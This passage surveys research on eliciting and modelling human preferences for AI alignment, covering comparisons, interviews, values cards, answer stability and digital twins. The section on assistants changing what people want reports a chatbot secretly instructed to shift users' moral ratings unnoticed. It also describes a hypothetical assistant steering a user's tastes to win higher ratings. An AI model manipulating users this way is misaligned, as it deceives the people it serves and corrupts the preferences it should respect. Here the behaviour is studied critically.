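Designers can ask fewer questions by inferring some of the answers. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends doing this after every comparison. If Ruth prefers soup to pizza and pizza to curry, the assistant records that she prefers soup to curry and never asks. Ten dinners make 45 pairs, but a good sorting method can rank them with 22 questions. Inferring answers this way also guarantees that her recorded preferences never form a cycle. But if she would in fact have chosen curry over soup, the assistant won't detect the error.

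Some questions aren't worth asking, because the answer would make no difference. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment on assistants that ask clarifying questions. Two researchers rated candidate questions by whether each drew out a preference that could affect the assistant's recommendation, and kept only the best question for each of 18 small decisions.

### What people want from heart transplants

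Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, asked people what they wanted the US system for allocating donor hearts to achieve, then used the answers to design a policy. Earlier researchers commonly asked which of two patients should come first, or which attributes of a patient should count for more. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this approach confuses means with ends. Someone who picks the sicker patient may want to prevent deaths on the waiting list. But she can't easily tell how many deaths a rule favouring sicker patients would prevent, or how many years of life would be lost if some of those patients died soon after surgery, whereas a simulation can estimate both.

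Participants therefore compared results for the whole system. In one example, Option B had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than Option A, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from disadvantaged communities. Each option listed six outcomes in all, and participants could answer that it was too close to call. This method leaves out anything people care about in the decisions themselves, such as whether it is fair to pass over the person who has waited longest.

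The study assumes a linear utility function and gives a mathematical reason for some such restriction. A person might be satisfied only by particular combinations of half the outcomes, so her view of one combination would reveal nothing about the others. Six outcomes have 20 such combinations, and 20 outcomes have 184,756. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, even finding the best result for two people can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

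Their algorithm starts with every possible set of six weights. In its cutting phase, it chooses two options that divide the remaining sets near the middle, and the participant's answer rules out the sets inconsistent with that answer. This narrows the sets quickly at first but can stall before the weights are precise enough. After at most 30 questions, the algorithm moves to a sieving phase.

In the sieving phase, the algorithm searches millions of hypothetical options, scaled so that the one a participant would like best has its six outcomes in the same proportions as her six weights. Finding her favourite option therefore reveals her weights. The algorithm draws a small random sample, has her rank it through comparisons, and discards every option that her answers show can't beat the best one in the sample. It repeats this until few options remain. It also uses her answers from the cutting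 phase, so it can discard many options without asking more questions.

If every answer is correct, the estimated weights will fall within a chosen distance of the true ones. In simulations, the two phases together needed fewer questions than either phase alone. One rival method needed about as few questions, but the two-phase algorithm had 30% less error when the simulated answers were noisy.

The researchers then recruited people from academic communities. Twenty-six finished, making 17 to 74 comparisons each, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 gave up after an average of 8.3 comparisons, and the researchers excluded them. Fourteen of the 26 had doctorates, so the group's average weights demonstrate the method but are poor evidence of what the American public or heart patients want.

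Each participant also answered ten comparisons that the algorithm had not used. The estimated weights correctly predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80% excluding those too close to call. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when the researchers forgave errors on options whose estimated utilities differed by 0.1 or less.

Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing, and the researchers tested whether language models could use these explanations to make better predictions. None did better than the linear model, which got 82.3% of this group's answers right. The best language model got 73.1% from the explanations and past answers alone, and 79.2% when it also had the linear model's weights and prediction. The gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four of the 130 answers, too small to show that the linear model is better, but the result suggests that the explanations added little to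 the information in the comparisons.

Finally, the researchers averaged the participants' weights and used US transplant data from January to March 2019 to train a policy that maximised the resulting utility. They then simulated the policy on the donors and patients from April to December.

| Outcome | Average weight | Current US policy | Most life years first | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
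|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate for biologically hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Transplant rate for disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
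| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| **Utility, as a share of perfect foresight** | | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The 95% compares the optimised policy with a planner who knew in advance every donor and patient who would arrive. Both scores use the same average weights, so the figure measures how well the policy fulfils the estimated values and doesn't test whether the estimate is right. Current policy scores 66%, though it wasn't designed to meet this standard. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years already reaches 92% without using the participants' weights. Using the weights raises the score to 95%, mostly through more transplants for the two disadvantaged groups.

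### Interviews led by language models

Comparisons work well when a designer already knows which outcomes matter. An interview can bring up considerations the designer hadn't thought of, but someone has to conduct it. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to conduct the interviews.

Researchers recruited 388 participants and asked about three topics: which online articles a person would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. For five minutes, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented test cases for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases, and the researchers measured the probability it gave to the answer the person chose.

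The interviews beat the written paragraphs in six of ten settings, or seven of ten when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on every subject, although the sample was too small to be sure of this for the loaf of bread. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing. For email addresses, predictions based on the paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. This may have been chance, but some people also misdescribed their own preferences. One wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

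An interviewer may also change the views it is supposed to record. Li and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it, since people gave much the same answers to the new cases whether they had talked to GPT-4 or written a paragraph. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a preregistered study of 200 adults, did find an effect. Participants gave advice on dilemmas and filled in questionnaires about their values. Before advising on one dilemma, some discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed AI-written response. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. The two results are compatible, because talking through a dilemma is more likely to influence someone than answering questions about email addresses, but an interview about values is more like talking through a dilemma.

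### The case against preferences

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. The sample came from papers that cite four influential works, some of which established training on human comparisons, so the finding may not hold for the whole field. But substituting preferences for values is very common, and several critics think it is a mistake.

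One objection is that people can't rank everything. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better, but also not think they are equally good. If they were equal, adding $100 to one would make her choose it, and it plainly wouldn't. A utility function has to give each option a number, so it can only rank one higher or treat them as equal. The heart transplant study has the same problem because its basic model treats "too close to call" as an exact tie.

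Preferences also mix values with other influences, such as the habit that might explain Ruth's cake. Economists have proposed corrections, such as ignoring choices people make while addicted. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), as Gabriel does, that such corrections depend on somebody's own assumptions. They make a similar point about choosing which of infinitely many possible comparisons to ask about. A designer who wants to know whether Ruth values integrity must already know that a conflict between truth and kindness is a good test of it.

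*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI systems. A system could therefore score well by changing what people want. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, claims that even coherent preferences often cause social harm. It proposes a fixed moral minimum that would override many of people's actual preferences. Somebody has to decide what that minimum is, so this is no longer a method of finding out what people value.

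### Asking for values and reasons

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman describe an alternative in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They designed a process in which a language model interviews people about a specific situation, such as how a chatbot should answer a parent whose children are misbehaving. If someone replies with a slogan, the model asks about a meaningful choice they have made and what they paid attention to when making it. It then drops anything that mattered only as a means to an end.

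The model writes what remains on a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of the things the person attends to. This makes vague words more precise. "Honesty", for example, can become several cards, including one about matching claims to the strength of the evidence and another about speaking from the heart even when it is hard. Participants then see two cards and judge which is wiser in a given situation. One value counts as wiser than another if someone who had learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second, perhaps because the first clarifies what was really important about the second or balances it against other concerns. These judgments link the cards into a moral graph, which combines the values of many people.

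Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including one about abortion. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others hadn't judged their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had identified these people as experts.

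These results are encouraging for a process that has to be acceptable to people who disagree. But people can be satisfied with a card because it is flattering or well written, so their approval is weaker evidence that it describes how they choose. The study left training a model on the graph to future work. The method also still depends on paired comparisons, though of values instead of chatbot answers, so the same questions about cost and error apply.

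### In defence of preference data

Critics accept some uses of preference data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks and situations where people are willing to weigh their values against one another. It also acknowledges that utility functions are useful because they are compact. A complete list of Ruth's comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance about a dinner that wasn't on it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticise training on comparisons, but they acknowledge that it has made models' answers less harmful and more to users' liking.

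The reasons people give aren't necessarily more reliable than their choices. The participant with the rule about email addresses stated it clearly and then broke it. Preference data are easier to check, since a researcher can hold back ten comparisons and count how many the model predicts correctly. Nobody has a test this simple for a values card. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe richer models of value as mostly theoretical so far, with few working examples.

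This matters more the further a new situation is from those the assistant learned from. For ordinary weeknight dinners, the assistant might learn most of what it needs to know from forty comparisons. But if Ruth's children start spending Fridays with their grandparents, her old comparisons will still favour pizza. An assistant that had also asked why she liked Friday pizza would know that her main reason for choosing it had gone.

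## Testing whether people's answers are stable

Forty comparisons may be enough to predict Ruth's weeknight dinners, but only if she would give much the same answers next week. Psychologists expect the makers of a questionnaire to check that people's answers are stable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that most surveys that collect moral preferences for AI systems ask each person only once.

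An assistant can test its estimate of Ruth's values in several ways, and how her answers fail a test is a clue to what went wrong.

| Check | What Ruth does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question on several later days | Switches back and forth | Noise, often because she likes both options about equally |
| Ask the same question on several later days | Answers erratically at first, then settles | A preference formed during the asking |
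| Reword the question without changing the facts | Accepts a burger that is 80% lean but not one that is 20% fat | Dependence on framing |
| Reverse the order of the options | Picks whichever dinner comes first | Dependence on order |
| Predict answers that the assistant held back | Often departs from the prediction | Noise, or a model that leaves out something she cares about |
| Ask before and after she has thought it over | Changes once, explains why and keeps to the new answer | A real change of mind |

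These explanations are easy to confuse if the assistant asks only twice. If Ruth picks soup in March and pizza in April, she may have changed her mind, or she may just have been in the mood for pizza. Asking her again in May and asking why she switched both help to tell which.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Changing the form of a question can reverse the answer. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, an average gain of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, an average gain of $3.94.

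Participants chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it, but people often chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants (73%) did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so random mistakes can't explain the pattern.

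Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people handle the two questions differently. When setting a price, people start from the amount they could win, $16, and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds. When choosing between the bets, they pay more attention to the chance of winning.

Later work in this tradition concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than recalling an existing one. *Constructive Alignment* therefore treats every elicitation as an intervention. It also cites evidence that after making a choice, people tend to value the option they picked more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak. Suppose the assistant asks Ruth to choose between a mushroom risotto and an aubergine curry, and she has never eaten either. She picks the risotto more or less at random and from then on thinks of herself as someone who likes risotto.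 Her answers will be stable even though they record a preference that the first question created.

### What is left of framing effects

The wording of a question can change people's answers even when its form stays the same. In a problem Tversky and Kahneman devised in 1981, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. About three quarters of participants chose the certain option. Another group read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. About three quarters of this group chose the gamble.

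The usual explanation is prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people tend to prefer the certain option. Losing 400 feels more than two thirds as bad as losing 600, so they tend to prefer the gamble when the outcomes are described as losses.

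This effect has held up well. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, notes that hundreds of papers report it. *Online panels in social science research* found it in every sample tested. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 73.7% chose the certain option when the question mentioned lives saved and 41.0% when it mentioned deaths. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least about a third of them would have answered differently with the other wording. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* found a slightly larger effect than Many Labs, an earlier replication project. The odds of choosing the gamble were about 3.5 times as high when the question mentioned deaths.

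Psychologists once claimed that holding a hot coffee or sitting at a dirty desk could change a person's moral judgments, but Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, describes how such claims repeatedly failed to replicate. Kühberger also reports very small and mostly insignificant effects for goal framing, which stresses either the benefits of doing something or the disadvantages of not doing it. Descriptions such as "80% lean" and "20% fat" do seem to affect people reliably, but recent research suggests that the effect shrinks or disappears once they have tried the product. So an assistant should be more careful about wording when it asks Ruth about food she has never eaten.

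Knobe thinks that framing effects may not involve unstable judgments. In the disease problem, the certain option seems right to him under one wording and the gamble seems right under the other, but it also seems obvious to him that the right answer can't depend on the wording. He has all three intuitions at once, and each may be stable. If he is right, asking a question in the same wording every week will never reveal the conflict. The assistant has to use both wordings, and if the answers differ, it can show Ruth the two versions side by side and ask which answer she would stand by.

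Rewording a question is a fair test of stability only if the facts stay the same. Governments can describe aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as an expense, which give people different reasons to consider. Similarly, if the assistant calls Friday's dinner "pizza" in one question and "an evening when the children stay at the table" in another, Ruth can reasonably give different answers.

### Asking the same moral question again

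Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people repeat their moral choices when the facts and the wording stay the same. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the descriptions covered each patient's years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work after the transplant and weight. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the features, which made repeats harder to recognise. They recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

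People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but departed from it 12 to 14% of the time on three pairs that divided the group. In the smaller study, with 19 people and simpler descriptions, they departed from it 10% of the time on the one pair that really divided them. The paper's abstract gives a wider range, 10 to 18%. The layout changed between repeats, so these figures include any effect of order as well as changes over time.

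Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. On one pair, they spent an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They also had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so they seldom saw a choice as a mistake. They switched more often when the two patients were nearly equal according to their own estimated weights. This is awkward for active elicitation, which relies on such close comparisons.

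The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to so few answers, since even models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89%. The models used to compare different people were fitted to data from all their sessions, which probably makes the gap between 80% and 73% look smaller than it is, but the gap is still surprisingly small.

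In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed between 6% and 20% of their answers, depending on the pair. Just under half belonged to groups that tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case their early answers are the better guide, or working out what mattered to them, in which case their later ones are. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons too.

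*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) found that deliberate changes of mind accounted for little of the instability in answers to a different moral question. In the study, 288 people rated six scenarios in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, then rated them again 6 to 8 days later. On a seven-point scale, 49% of ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint. The shifts that crossed it were large, averaging 3.6 points.

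Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned that when people change their minds for a reason, the change should last. But in a third round, people who had changed a rating were more likely to change it again. About 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the scenarios had changed their mind about at least one, and they made only about 17% of the changes between the first two rounds. All three studies used imaginary cases with nothing at stake for participants. People might be more consistent when deciding about a real patient or their own dinner.

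### How accurate a model can be

If Ruth doesn't always agree with herself, no model can agree with all her answers. Suppose she answers a set of two-option questions twice and gives the same answer on 80% of them. Suppose also that each answer matches her underlying preference with probability q, and that her errors are random and independent. Her two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

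q² + (1 − q)² = 0.80

q = (1 + √0.6) / 2 ≈ 0.89

A perfect model of her preferences would therefore match only about 89% of her single answers. A model that matched 80% would predict her answers as well as her own previous answers do. The 75.8% in the heart transplant study is hard to judge without knowing how often its participants gave the same answer when asked again. Disagreement between people, which Ought found among its judges, is a separate limit.

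The 89% figure depends on Ruth being equally reliable on every question. Suppose instead that she always gives the same answer to 60% of the questions and chooses at random on the other 40%. She will still agree with herself 80% of the time, because half of the random answers will match. But no model can be expected to match more than 80% of her answers, because she has no preference on the random ones. Most people are probably somewhere between these two cases, which puts the ceiling between 80% and 89%.

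Results for the hard kidney questions were close to this example. In the larger study, people gave their usual answer about 86% of the time, with large differences between individuals. This implies that any two of a person's answers to the same question would agree roughly 80% of the time.

Repeating questions helps if the errors are independent. If each answer has a probability q = 0.89 of matching Ruth's preference, the majority of three answers matches it about 96% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the same advertisement sways her every time. She will then agree with herself more often and be easier to predict, but her answers will be no closer to what she values.

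Keswani and colleagues found, as expected, that models trained on one person's answers made more errors when that person's answers were less stable. Error rates were about 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. In three of four tests, predictions for the least consistent people also got worse as the training answers got older.

### When the assistant changes what people want

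An assistant that talks to Ruth every day may change her preferences as well as record them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Participants then discussed four cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral conversation. The first chatbot tried to lower ratings above five and raise those below.

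High ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversations and to 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other four cases did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the influence.

Unusually high ratings tend to be lower the next time, and unusually low ones higher, even if nobody tries to change them. The chatbot always pushed in the same direction as this drift, which makes the result harder to interpret. The comparison ratings averaged close to the middle of the scale, where the drift would mostly cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but the sample was small, and only 26 people contributed to the result for low ratings. *Deflecting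 the Value Compass* found only a temporary shift, so it isn't yet clear how long such effects usually last.

Agreement with the user is a poor measure of an assistant's success if the assistant might influence what the user prefers. Suppose Ruth now rates a year of home cooking at 7 and a year of ready meals at 4, but would rate ready meals at 8 after eating them for a year. An assistant designed to get the highest rating at the end of the year will serve ready meals. Ruth will be satisfied and easy to predict, and she may give the same answers every week, however the questions are worded or ordered.

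*Constructive Alignment* discusses a model by Carroll and colleagues that treats a person's reward function as part of the state of the world, so a system's actions can change it. The model shows that existing methods favour a person's values from different times. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the values she had when the system observed her, while training on human feedback uses those she has when she judges the results.

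Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of the person's values. If Ruth would cook at home without the assistant, this rule forbids the ready meals, because she now prefers home cooking. But doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and the rule would probably recommend it much of the time.

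### Limits on influence, and room to change one's mind

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will influence preferences and proposes five limits on how they do it:

- The system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants and her longer-term values.
- She should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast compared with some baseline, such as what would have happened without the system.
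- Her factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second limit wouldn't protect Ruth from the ready meals, because by the time she looked back she would have come to like them, but the third might. To apply it, designers would estimate her preferences over time with and without the assistant, then cap both the difference at each step and the total. But nobody can observe her preferences directly, and choosing the baseline is a value judgment. For a teaching system, the right comparison may be a human tutor. For someone with an addiction, a baseline of no intervention would limit how far the system could weaken the addiction. The paper sketches these limits and leaves the measurements and thresholds to later work.

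Keswani and colleagues suggest choosing a method based on why a person's answers changed. If she has adopted new values, the system can give her recent answers more weight. If her answers are merely noisy, it can use training methods that tolerate noise. It can also point out her inconsistencies and let her decide what to do about them.

A system that resists every change would also fail people, because a good elicitation method should let them learn and revise their answers. Keswani and colleagues treat as legitimate the changes that come from experience and reflection, and *Constructive Alignment* regards preference change as natural. If Ruth learns from the assistant how much salt is in her usual pizza and starts ordering a different one, the assistant has influenced her, but it would be a mistake to hold her to her old answers.

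It is harder to tell this kind of influence from manipulation. One useful test would be whether the assistant could have talked Ruth into more salt as easily as less, as Teng's chatbot made people stricter about some cases and more lenient about others. If so, her new answer is poor evidence of what she values. The designers could also ask her again a few weeks later, without the assistant, and see whether she still agrees and can explain why.

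## Predicting considered judgments from quick ones

Ruth can give the same answer every week and still reach a different one after a weekend of reading and talking to her doctor. But the assistant can't ask her to do that for every dinner. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* estimates that one careful judgment could take five hours of research and deliberation. In that time Ruth could answer 600 questions at 30 seconds each. Ought proposed collecting many quick judgments and a few careful ones, then training a model to predict the careful ones.

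The quick judgments serve only as evidence of considered ones. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, slides on an early version of the project, Evans also considers building a system to satisfy quick judgments directly. He expected this to work at first, because quick and careful judgments often agree, but to go wrong eventually, because they sometimes differ. An assistant built that way might plan most of Ruth's dinners well but fail on the ones where thinking would have changed her mind.

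Ought also hoped the project would help with amplification, which uses sub-questions to strengthen judgments and requires fast models that can predict slow human judgments.

### Two tasks with three time limits

Ought built its dataset with researchers at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Evans and colleagues published the results in July 2018. Most participants were volunteers from social media who wanted to get better at judging probabilities.

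The first task, Fermi comparisons, is named after the rough calculations that physicists call Fermi estimates. Participants judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, without looking anything up. For example, is the population of Moscow, multiplied by the angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1.45, less than 15 million? Someone in a hurry might guess, but with a little more time she might reason that Moscow has about 13 million people, so the product is less than 15 million only if the hands almost overlap. At 1.45 they are far apart, so the answer is no.

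In the second task, participants used a search engine to judge whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true. Fact-checkers at the website PolitiFact had already ruled on each statement.

Participants gave a probability for each claim and could then revise it twice. On Fermi questions, they had a total of 15 seconds to reach the quick judgment, 75 seconds for the medium one and 255 seconds for the slow one. On political statements, the totals were 30, 120 and 480 seconds. Even the slowest judgment therefore took at most eight minutes, far less than five hours, and participants could stop sooner.

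The Fermi data contain 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions. The political data contain 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 statements. Some people did both tasks, and the report gives a total of about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. The median participant answered only five questions in each task, so the data contain little information about any one person.

### What the algorithms could predict

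The researchers held back some of the slow judgments and scored each algorithm on how well it predicted them, using mean squared error. For example, if a participant settled on 90% and the algorithm predicted 50%, the squared error was 0.4² = 0.16. The target was the participant's conclusion, even if that conclusion was wrong.

To imitate a cheaper dataset, the researchers also removed most of the slow judgments from the training data, keeping them for 10% of participant-question pairs in one version and 3% in another.

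Several of the algorithms used collaborative filtering, which can predict your rating of a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. One version looked for the most similar participants. Another, singular value decomposition (SVD), summarised each participant and each question in a few numbers. Two neural networks also learned such summaries, and predicted how a judgment would develop over time. A simpler method, hierarchical regression, pooled everyone's judgments on a question and estimated how they changed with time, ignoring who had made each judgment and what the question was about.

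| Mean squared error | Fermi: all slow judgments | Fermi: 10% kept | Fermi: 3% kept | Political: all slow judgments | Political: 10% kept | Political: 3% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Most similar participants | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
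| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Neural network, linear over time | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Knows the truth, predicts the average answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Knows the truth, predicts certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

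On Fermi questions, always answering 50% gives a squared error of 0.138, or a typical miss of about 37 percentage points (the square root). With all the slow judgments available for training, the best algorithm reduced the error to 0.098, or 31 points. With only 3% of them, the best result was 0.112, or 33 points, which keeps about two thirds of the improvement in squared error. On political statements, the best algorithm did barely better than always answering 50%.

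Most of the improvement survived, which is encouraging for Ought's idea. But the table has no row for an algorithm trained only on the few slow judgments, so we can't tell from it how much the quick ones contributed. The researchers also removed the participant's own quick answer in 80% of the test cases. In those cases the algorithm relied mostly on other people's judgments of the same question.

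The last two rows show how far a person's conclusion can be from the truth. Predicting that participants would be certain of the right answer every time did much worse than always predicting 50%, because participants were often unsure or wrong. It worked much better to predict the average answer participants gave to true claims for each true claim, and the average they gave to false claims for each false one. Evans and colleagues concluded that a language model good enough to work out the facts would improve the predictions, but the models they tried in 2018 overfitted the small dataset.

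Hierarchical regression did best in most of the table, which is worrying for Ruth's assistant because the method makes the same prediction for everyone and so learned nothing about individuals.

### Why the dataset failed

Evans and colleagues acknowledged that their dataset was a poor test of the idea, partly because quick and slow judgments were too similar. Slow judgments were more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped. In the earlier pilot, which had different time limits, each increase in time moved participants from one side of 50% to the other in only 5 to 13% of cases. Extra time also tended to increase the squared error on political statements, because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy.

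Differences between participants were also hard to tell from noise. The researchers couldn't rule out that the best two thirds of participants were equally skilled. This was partly because a single probability reveals little about the person who gave it, since people gave answers near certainty on easy questions and near 50% on hard ones. Finally, there were too few questions for an algorithm to learn to predict from a question's wording how difficult people would find it.

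They suggested collecting more answers from each person, collecting richer answers such as written reviews, and using tasks that require more research. They also recommended questions that aren't about objective facts. Both tasks in the project had factual answers, so it never tested whether quick judgments can predict what people value. Evans had said in his slides that judgments involving preferences were the real interest. The group started a third task, in which researchers rated how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

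Factual questions may be a misleading guide to questions of value. Research on a factual question tends to pull everyone towards the same answer, but if Ruth and her sister each spend a weekend thinking about salt and family dinners, they may end up further apart than they started. An algorithm would then have more individual variation to learn from, but it could no longer improve its predictions by working out the right answer.

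### Simulating individual people

Language models have since removed one obstacle, because they have learned from so much text that they can make a reasonable guess about how people will answer a question that nobody in the dataset has seen. Researchers now use these models to build digital twins, which are simulations of particular people. They usually put what a person has said into the model's prompt and tell it to answer new questions as that person would.

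The best-known study is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories and views on social issues. Participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent they were. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

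The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The researchers withheld the answers they wanted to predict and dropped questions that overlapped too much with the interview.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
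| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from both | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other people's answers to the target questions | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The combined simulation is 92% as accurate as the person herself, but giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% on that scale. The simulation closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. This is a substantial gain, and it comes from information about the individual, which the Ought project never managed to use.

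Some of the gain is less impressive because participants sometimes mentioned the answer in passing. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten and provide a basis for inferring it in another four in ten. Some inferences are simple, such as that a full-time student probably has no boss. The method also works with less material, since interviews with 80% of the text removed still gave 67.1%.

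The simulations did much worse at predicting what people do with money. In the economic games, their average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29 with the interview and survey and 0.27 with demographics alone, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when incentives change. An assistant with a transcript of everything Ruth says about food could have the same problem.

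They also measured eight distortions across the whole sample. Answers from simulations based on demographics varied only 70% as much as real people's, and adding the interviews and surveys raised this to 87%. The richer simulations still exaggerated the effects of the experiments by a median factor of 4.9, down from 8.2. They were no less likely than the simpler ones to choose the option that earns the most money.

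### Twins that resemble everyone

A second large project had less favourable results. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, for an average of 2.4 hours each, on topics ranging from personality to financial literacy. Each person's simulated twin then had to predict their answers in 17 tasks, mostly classic experiments on biased judgment. The twins were 71.7% accurate, compared with 81.7% for people repeating the tasks and 59.2% for random guesses. That made them 88% as accurate as the people themselves, but their improvement over guessing was only a little over half as large as the people's.

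These percentages give partial credit for near misses. An answer of 6 when the person said 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 counts as 83% accurate, which is one reason random guesses score so high.

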